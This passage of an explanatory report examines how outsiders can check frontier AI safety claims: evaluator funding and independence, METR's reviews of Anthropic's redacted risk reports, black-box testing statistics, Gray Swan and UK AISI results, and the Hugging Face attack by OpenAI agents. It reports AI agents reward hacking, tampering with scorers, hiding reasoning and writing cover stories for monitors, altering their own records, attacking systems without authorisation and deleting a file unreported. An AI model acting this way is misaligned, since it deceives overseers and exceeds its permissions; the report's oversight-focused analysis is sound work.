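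Evidence from outside the company therefore made up for the document's weaknesses, but only after people had been using the model for some time. A regulator who had to decide on the day of release could not have used that evidence.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 came from outside the developers, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than expected by chance.

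Developers do most of the safety evaluation of their own models. The few outsiders who check this work may share blind spots, which would affect several developers' model cards. Brundage and colleagues describe this field as a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. Most of them test what models can do, and few examine a developer's security or management.

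The study cannot show whether internal results are less accurate than external ones. A developer's staff can test a version without safeguards and look inside the model, so they may find problems that an outsider with ordinary access would miss. They also have more reason to stop looking early or describe a bad result gently. To find out which effect is stronger, someone would have to repeat a sample of both internal and external tests and compare the results. In the study's count, a quick benchmark and a month of adversarial testing are each one evaluation, and the only funding included is what evaluators and funders disclose.

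Social ties, as well as money, can compromise an evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for a study it carried out inside the company this autumn, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) still argues that METR is not independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. He adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

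The last point is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But a captured reviewer is unlikely to have written the May review. METR's criticisms there are specific enough for Anthropic to dispute, and readers can weigh them without trusting METR's overall verdict.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's private risk report

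A review that METR published in October 2026 comes close to directly comparing judgments of a safety claim made with and without the full documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the August report, while the public could read only a redacted version. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

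Much of the difference between the public and private versions concerns how Anthropic monitors AI agents working inside the company. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring misses some of this work and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic describes the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

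The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but their reason was less reassuring. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The examples Anthropic had withheld led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

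The missing passages made little difference to the overall verdict, since someone who read only the public version and accepted Anthropic's conclusion would have agreed with METR. But that reader would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked, and nobody outside can estimate by how much because the examples remain private. This error could soon matter more than it did in July. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, that protection weakens as the models improve, and the company has to rely more on its monitoring.

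Redaction probably biases public documents in favor of a developer's safeguards, even when nobody intends to mislead. Publishing a weakness in a monitoring system helps anyone trying to evade it, so the developer has a good security reason to withhold facts that count against its safeguards. A reader who finds a redaction in a passage about safeguards should lower their opinion of those safeguards a little.

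This is still one review of one document, from a company that agreed to let outsiders read it. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the report. They did not inspect the monitoring itself, so the case compares two versions of Anthropic's account and cannot show how accurate either is. They also did not record a judgement from the public version before reading the private one. A better experiment would give each version to a different team and compare their conclusions. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

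METR's other work with private documents gives mixed results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted little that was important to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside the four companies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

The August report's section on automated R&D is a worse case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of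 the private figures. Someone who read only the public version could as easily have assumed a speed-up of 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The private documents affected this judgement about the threshold, which could trigger action.

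METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers can see some of the benchmark analysis, which gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, but not much of what persuaded METR to settle on two. They therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

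### Models used only inside the company

METR's May verdict on Opus 4.6 relied partly on what the public had or had not reported about the model. No such evidence exists for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

Public documents tend to omit unreleased models because developers usually write system cards for releases. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a card may explain how an internal model helped to build the released one but leave out the internal model's other work, such as ongoing research or testing other models. Anthropic, however, published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, and its August risk report covers an unreleased "Model 2".

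Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its work. It is any model that a developer uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. In April 2026 they proposed disclosures on four subjects and chose one item from each as the priority:

| Subject | Priority disclosure | Why a developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking | Rivals learn its plans and may speed up |
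| Use | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | It reveals working methods, and a low share looks bad |
| Safeguards | What protections are in place | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn to evade them |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours it watches for, and its planned response | It exposes weak procedures |

The longer list includes how long models work without human direction and whether the company has tested their ability to fool its monitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a public summary and sensitive details only for regulators and trusted evaluators. California already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues argue that descriptions of alignment training are mostly safe to publish because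 they rarely reveal a specific vulnerability, whereas details of a monitoring system can.

They acknowledge two problems that are harder to solve. A company that has to publish unwelcome findings may look for fewer of them, and outsiders can't easily check what it reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. This argument is less convincing for internal models than for public ones, because a false statement about an internal model may never be discovered unless there is an accident or a whistleblower.

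Inspecting a developer's systems would help more than reading its documents alone. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, although on-site evaluation is common in industries such as nuclear power. Even during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. METR found it especially useful to know the date on which each model became available to most employees. A developer could publish that date in one line, which would let outsiders see how long models are used internally before their public release.

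The gap between what developers publish and what they know internally seems to be large. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for human monitors. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

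The story relies on anonymous sources and includes no test results, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, though it is good evidence that they matter. Some of what they can do is already public. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the gap exists. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If developers stop releasing their best models, documentation that depends on releases will cover only the weaker ones.

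### Long documents and repeatable tests

The system card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, by Free Systems' count, and Anthropic's August risk report has 186 pages. A developer could argue that outsiders already have more documentation than they can use, but professional assessors can cope with that much reading. A fast reader can finish the card in about two hours, and a language model can do a first search of either document for very little money.

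Length also has benefits. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through a series of admissions deep in the company's August report. Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance had left unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. Outsiders had little chance of discovering any of this themselves, and a ten-page summary might well have left it out.

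Longer safety documents don't help much if they leave out the method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their competitors' system cards for practical ideas about alignment training or monitoring, but the cards aren't detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. A university laboratory has little chance of reproducing what a card describes if specialists with their own frontier models can't do it.

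A short account of a test can be enough for others to repeat it, if it includes the prompts, the scoring rules, the tools and number of attempts the model had, the exact model version, and every result. Few companies in the Transparency Index published even the code and prompts for their capability tests. There are some good reasons to withhold them. A prompt about making a pathogen may itself be dangerous, and developers can train on published questions, which spoils the test. Cotra admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

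Developers could often get around this by publishing harmless sample questions and the full scoring rules, and giving the remaining questions to an evaluator they don't fund. Outsiders could then check a claim about a released model, but for Model 2 they would also need access to the model.

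## Testing safety without the developer's documents

An outsider who doesn't trust a system card can test the product instead. A black-box test needs only an account and some money for usage, and the developer doesn't control the result. However, some tests break the terms of use, and the tester could lose the account.

### From single answers to a failure rate

One alarming answer proves that a model can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot fails to send someone with signs of a heart attack to hospital. Estimating the rate takes five steps:

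1. Choose the behaviour and define it narrowly. Two graders could disagree about "bad medical advice", but they can usually agree on whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance.
2. Sample situations that resemble real ones, with different ages and symptoms, bad spelling, and conversations in which the chest pain comes up only in the tenth message.
3. Run each situation several times in fresh conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.
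4. Grade the answers, and have people check a sample of the grades.
5. Report the failure rate with the number of trials and the uncertainty.

With 12 failures in 400 independent trials, the failure rate is 3%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 4.7%.

The definition in the first step can change the result completely. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which the prompt told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what you can work out for yourself, and Astra used the engine in none of the next five games and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but the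 95% upper limit on engine use in those games is 45%, well below the lower limit of 86% for the first 20, so the wording clearly made a difference. Whether the first 20 games count as cheating is arguable, since OpenAI trains the model to use tools.

Evaluators with thousands of answers to grade usually use another language model as the judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked an AI judge against human review of programming tasks and found it highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) treats both AI judges and human inspection as potentially unreliable. It plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one, but the program can't detect other shortcuts. At NIST, the US standards agency, people confirmed every successful cheat that the agency's tool reported, but the agency warns that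 the tool may have missed some.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once n reaches a few dozen.

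| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes 3,000 trials could therefore still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Its true failure rate may also be zero. The figure of 1,000 means only that a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure in the trials.

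The calculation assumes independent trials, but repeats of the same prompt are not fully independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 prompts run 100 times each. If the model always fails on some kinds of prompt and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit is that for 30 trials, about 10% instead of 0.1%. Most models fall between these extremes, so a report should give the number of different situations as well as the number of runs.

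Grading errors also affect the results. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit to 0.2%. One that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would make a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% appear to fail about ten times as often as it does.

### Why real use can be worse than the test

Even a perfectly graded test can only put an upper limit on the failure rate in situations like those tested. Suppose 2% of real conversations are of a kind the tester never thought of, and the model fails in a tenth of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit from 3,000 trials without a failure, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the additional failures.

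*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most covered only the model, not the setting in which people use it.

An AI agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who ran each agent separately would find a low rate of cheating, which is a poor guide to how the same agents behave in a team.

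Measured rates of cheating vary a lot between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models never cheated in its tests. But METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). No single figure describes how often a model cheats, so a developer that is allowed to choose the test can choose one that makes its model look good.

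### What testers can't see from outside

Some gaps remain however many trials a tester runs, because the missing facts concern the developer's side of the service.

Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on can't rule out that it was trained on the test questions. They can write new questions and keep them private, but to test a closed model they have to send those questions to the developer's servers.

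The version matters because a developer can change a model without changing the product name. A result from March may not apply in June, and a tester who sees a different failure rate can't tell whether the model changed or the difference is due to chance. Running the same prompts every week can reveal a large change, but not its cause.

Chatbots also have hidden instructions, which the developer adds before the user's first message. These might tell the model to be cautious about medicine. A tester who reaches the same model through a programming interface may not get those instructions, and so measures something different from what the public uses.

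Finally, outside testers may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate safeguard blocked it. Many services run programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests or answers. If the classifier stops most of them, the model may be much more dangerous when someone gets around the classifier or when a company uses the model internally without it.

A tester can still establish how the current product behaves in the situations tested. That is enough to warn users about a chatbot that fails to call an ambulance, but not to predict what happens after an update or inside the company.

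### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that covers 17 benchmarks. Its cheating test compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This definition is broader than cheating on an exam, and some readers would call the storage example carelessness.

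| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Readers can't make this comparison from system cards, because each developer tests its own models in its own way. In the table, where every model faced the same scenarios and grading, the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

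The differences near the top are much less certain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs, and the best score, 0.8%, would mean a single cheat. Some scenarios must have more than one, but the best score is still based on very few cheats. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. The tracker's results are enough to distinguish Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7 with confidence, but barely enough to distinguish it from Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%.

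A low score on one hazard also doesn't carry over to others. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Single-attempt scores can also make a model seem safer than it is. Gray Swan puts the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account first, but Gray Swan found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

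Gray Swan publishes its results by model and environment but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests and have to trust Gray Swan's grading, much as they must trust a developer's. The company says it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker.

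Other evaluators have similar ties. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 38% of the non-profit's 2025 revenue came from unconditional personal donations by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Publishing the percentage lets readers judge how much it matters, which they can't do for an evaluator that discloses nothing.

### Tests by government institutes

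The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access that ordinary testers don't have, and publishes some of what it finds. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's model before release, with the classifiers for cyberattacks switched off. In the simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

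A black-box tester would have struggled to find this, because the classifiers exist to block such activity. But AISI's result overstates what a member of the public would see. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which safeguards were also disabled, warns that its results don't reflect public deployment. Gray Swan's low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't contradict the simulation, because AISI tested an earlier version, on a different behaviour, without its classifiers.

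Government evaluators also have limited access. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating tried it at least sometimes. AISI used an AI monitor to count cases, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. AISI also analysed the models' written reasoning, but left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to theirs. Asking the models afterwards was no substitute, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

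AISI also made its own failures public. During one of its evaluations, agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the real internet, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI and Anthropic later agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. If the second explanation is right, good behaviour in such tests would be less reassuring. Even a government tester working with the developer couldn't determine which explanation was correct.

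Access depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported this as a first. Oral (2026) reported in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* that only selected US organisations had access to the model for the time being. That restriction would exclude a British institute, but it does little to explain Anthropic's decision.

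Later that month, the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Political pressure may have influenced the first refusal too, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

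In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its access to models before release, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The same month, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained Anthropic's general policy of not publishing safety information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. That is a reasonable argument for private access, but it makes the September decision harder to understand, since AISI does this kind of evaluation.

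How much outsiders lose depends on who replaces AISI. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that Washington alone would handle reviews, along with concern about how little is public about the US administration's AI security framework. A US government test may be just as thorough, but it won't help assessors outside government if the results stay private.

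### What METR needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack

Real incidents can reveal behaviour that no tester thought to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much of what happened outsiders could have worked out.

| Question | Evidence without OpenAI's records | METR's finding |
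|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? | Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 | Confirmed |
| Who was responsible? | No public confirmation until OpenAI gave it on July 21 | OpenAI's agents |
| How many agents took part? | Traces left at Hugging Face, at most | About 700, from about 1,200 using a shared message board |
| What were they after? | Solutions to the test, according to early reports | Mainly information about how the test was scored |
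| Did they alter their own records? | Nothing | Yes, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated |

The agents' motive is the most useful comparison because METR could check an earlier explanation. According to The Decoder in July, OpenAI's explanation was that the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR found that many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. This affects what a developer should fix, because better protection for the answers would address theft but wouldn't stop agents from attacking the scoring system when a task can't be solved.

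To reach that finding, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited them back after they questioned how it had compiled the first datasets, and again after they pointed out that the records were incomplete. Someone who received a single set of documents and could not ask for more would have had a narrower view of the incident.

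METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact anything not already public. It limited quotations of raw reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. The investigation did not cover an earlier incident during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes. METR also had too much text to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

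Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that a new standard for independent evaluators can't stop the hope of future access from shaping their findings. METR's report gives this concern some support. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from calling in investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission makes the report more trustworthy on the facts of the attack. Its praise for OpenAI's openness warrants more caution, because keeping companies' goodwill matters most there.

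### Incident databases, staff and courts

Databases collect many incidents smaller than the serious one METR investigated, and describe them in much less detail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users of AI agents, drawn from the programming site GitHub and two discussion forums, Hacker News and LessWrong. An AI classifier rated 41% of the reports as involving no real damage and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe.

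Nobody has verified the reports. All three sites attract programmers, so the database probably contains far too few incidents involving, say, teenagers or patients. It also doesn't record how often agents worked properly, so if the number of reports doubles, agents may have become worse, or twice as many people may be using them.

Users can report only the failures they notice. "Overeagerness", in which an agent does more than the user asked, appears in 43% of reports, and reward hacking in only 6%. Users quickly notice when an agent deletes the wrong folder, but they can miss reward hacking because successful cheating makes a task look finished. The 6% is therefore probably too low and can't be fairly compared with the figures for other categories. The database is better for finding kinds of failure to test than for estimating how common they are.

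Even public evidence can go unrecognised. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks, making some edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. The wiki was on the public internet, but outsiders had little reason to look there. With the company's records, they would have known where to start.

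Staff can disclose what happens inside a company, including information about models that no outsider can test. Mills's November report on unreleased models is an example. The people who speak to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. Their accounts are most useful when they include details a regulator could check, such as a date or a document it could request.

A court can force a company to hand over internal documents, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, cases take years, and many settle before the documents become public. Lawsuits also cover only harm that somebody can afford to sue over. An assessor should separate what a party alleges from what an exhibit shows, and shouldn't take an absence of lawsuits as a sign of safety.

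All these sources miss incidents that only the developer noticed. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents in its study of the major AI companies' internal agents, and that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious. If these logs also recorded the total number of agent runs, outsiders could calculate an incident rate.

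## Measuring effects on people and society

Outsiders can measure bias and harmful content, which are properties of the model, with the methods used for safety tests. They can check, for example, whether its answers stereotype women or contain abuse. Job losses, learning, loneliness and changes of opinion happen to people, so nobody can observe them by questioning a chatbot.

A flaw in a model can have a large effect on people or almost none, depending on how the model is used. Suppose a model for screening job applications passes 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. If every employer used the model and followed its advice, women would pass 5 percentage points less often. If only one employer in ten did, the average loss would be half a point. A tester can measure the model's bias with a few thousand made-up CVs that differ only in the name, but estimating the effect on women also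 requires knowing how many employers use the model and how often recruiters overrule it.

| Effect | Evidence that could show it | What a developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Payroll records from before and after employers adopt AI | Which kinds of work people use the model for |
| Learning | A randomised trial with a final exam taken without AI | How each student used the model |
| Loneliness | A randomised trial, or repeated surveys of the same people | When, how long and about what each person chatted |
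| Opinion | A randomised trial that asks for people's views before and after | What users ask about politics and what the model answers |

Employers, schools and the users themselves hold much of the rest.

### What developers report when they release a model

Reuel and colleagues published the final version of their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The study covers seven subjects that an assessor can examine without knowing how people use a model, although its title refers to social impacts. The team deliberately left out wider effects on trust, inequality and work.

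Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored what developers published at the launch of 186 models. On each subject, a release report got:

- **0** if it contained no evaluation
- **1** for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- **2** for a concrete result with little about the method
- **3** for enough detail to understand the result and its limits.

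A report could also earn 1 point on energy or money for technical details, such as the type of chip, that would let a reader estimate the energy used or money spent. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items, including some from later sources, and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

| Subject | Release reports that cover it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
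| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The average release report scored 0.56 out of 3. Google had the highest average of any developer, at 1.30, and xAI scored zero on every subject.

Environmental reporting fell after the third quarter of 2023. The quarterly scores average 1.7 for models released in 2022 and 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. A change in which developers released models could explain part of that fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer. The scores cover only launch documents, so they leave out the environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large, which appeared six to 18 months after release.

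The decline in reporting on bias is less clear. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release. But in the last quarter of the study, the average score for reporting on bias was 1.09, the highest since early 2023. That quarter included only 11 models, so the high score may be due to chance.

To find out why developers report so little, the team interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at companies. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. A more innocent explanation was that nobody has reliable methods for evaluating privacy or labour conditions. But a lack of methods is a poor excuse for not reporting environmental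 impact, since several developers used to publish such figures. The team found its interviewees through professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is.

### How much of the gap is silence

The study's best-known result is that developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 for detail, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The third-party results come from 231 sources published after the models' release. Outsiders produced 211 of these, and the other 20 came from developers that tested other companies' models alongside their own.

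This comparison between release reports and outsiders' papers is unfair to developers, because a release report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. Outside researchers don't get a zero for subjects they never studied, such as a model's privacy, because the team found their papers by searching for evaluations of each subject.

The published tables allow a rough correction. The 186 reports received 1,302 scores, and 873 of them were zeros. Without the zeros, the average rises from 0.56 to about 1.7, and the gap between release reports and outsiders' work shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.9. More than half of the gap is therefore silence. (The figure of 0.77 is higher than 0.56 because it includes evaluations that developers published later, which seem to average about 2.)

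Some of the remaining gap may exist because the team included only public leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers by outsiders. Reviewers expect a paper to explain its methods, and the scale gives higher scores for more detailed explanations. It does not measure the quality of the test, so a detailed account of a poor test could score 3.

The zeros still matter to anyone who has to choose a model on the day it comes out, because a customer looking for information about privacy usually finds none. But when developers do report a result, they explain it better than the headline comparison suggests.

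Outsiders fill the gaps unevenly. About half of their results concern sensitive content, which anyone can test by reading a model's answers. For Anthropic's models, Reuel and colleagues found 101 outside results on sensitive content and none on environmental impact. Outside work on financial cost typically scored only 1. The researchers report that the gap between developers and outsiders holds on all seven subjects, but their estimate for labour is close to zero and extremely uncertain because they had no outside results to compare.

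Even many outside tests may not reveal a trend. According to Stanford HAI, the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time do not exist.

### What developers' usage studies show

Documents published at a model's launch come too early to describe how people use it. A developer that runs its own service can study this later from the conversations on its servers. Developers usually take a sample of conversations, have a language model categorize each one, and publish only the totals, so that nobody outside the company sees what a particular person wrote.

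OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, found that most conversations were about everyday tasks and that the gap between men's and women's use was shrinking. OpenAI now publishes a regular data series called Signals. In October 2026 it added figures for nearly 100 countries on work requests, sorted into 165 activities such as preparing teaching materials or analysing business data. Researchers can download these figures, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

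A fall in the share of work requests is easy to misread as a fall in their number. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. If total requests grew by more than 60%, the number of work requests still rose. It probably did, because OpenAI describes strong growth in use.

The data also cover only individual plans, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains. When an employer buys company accounts, the requests its staff make on them no longer appear in the consumer figures. The fall in work use could therefore partly reflect AI becoming a normal part of office work, rather than people using it less for work.

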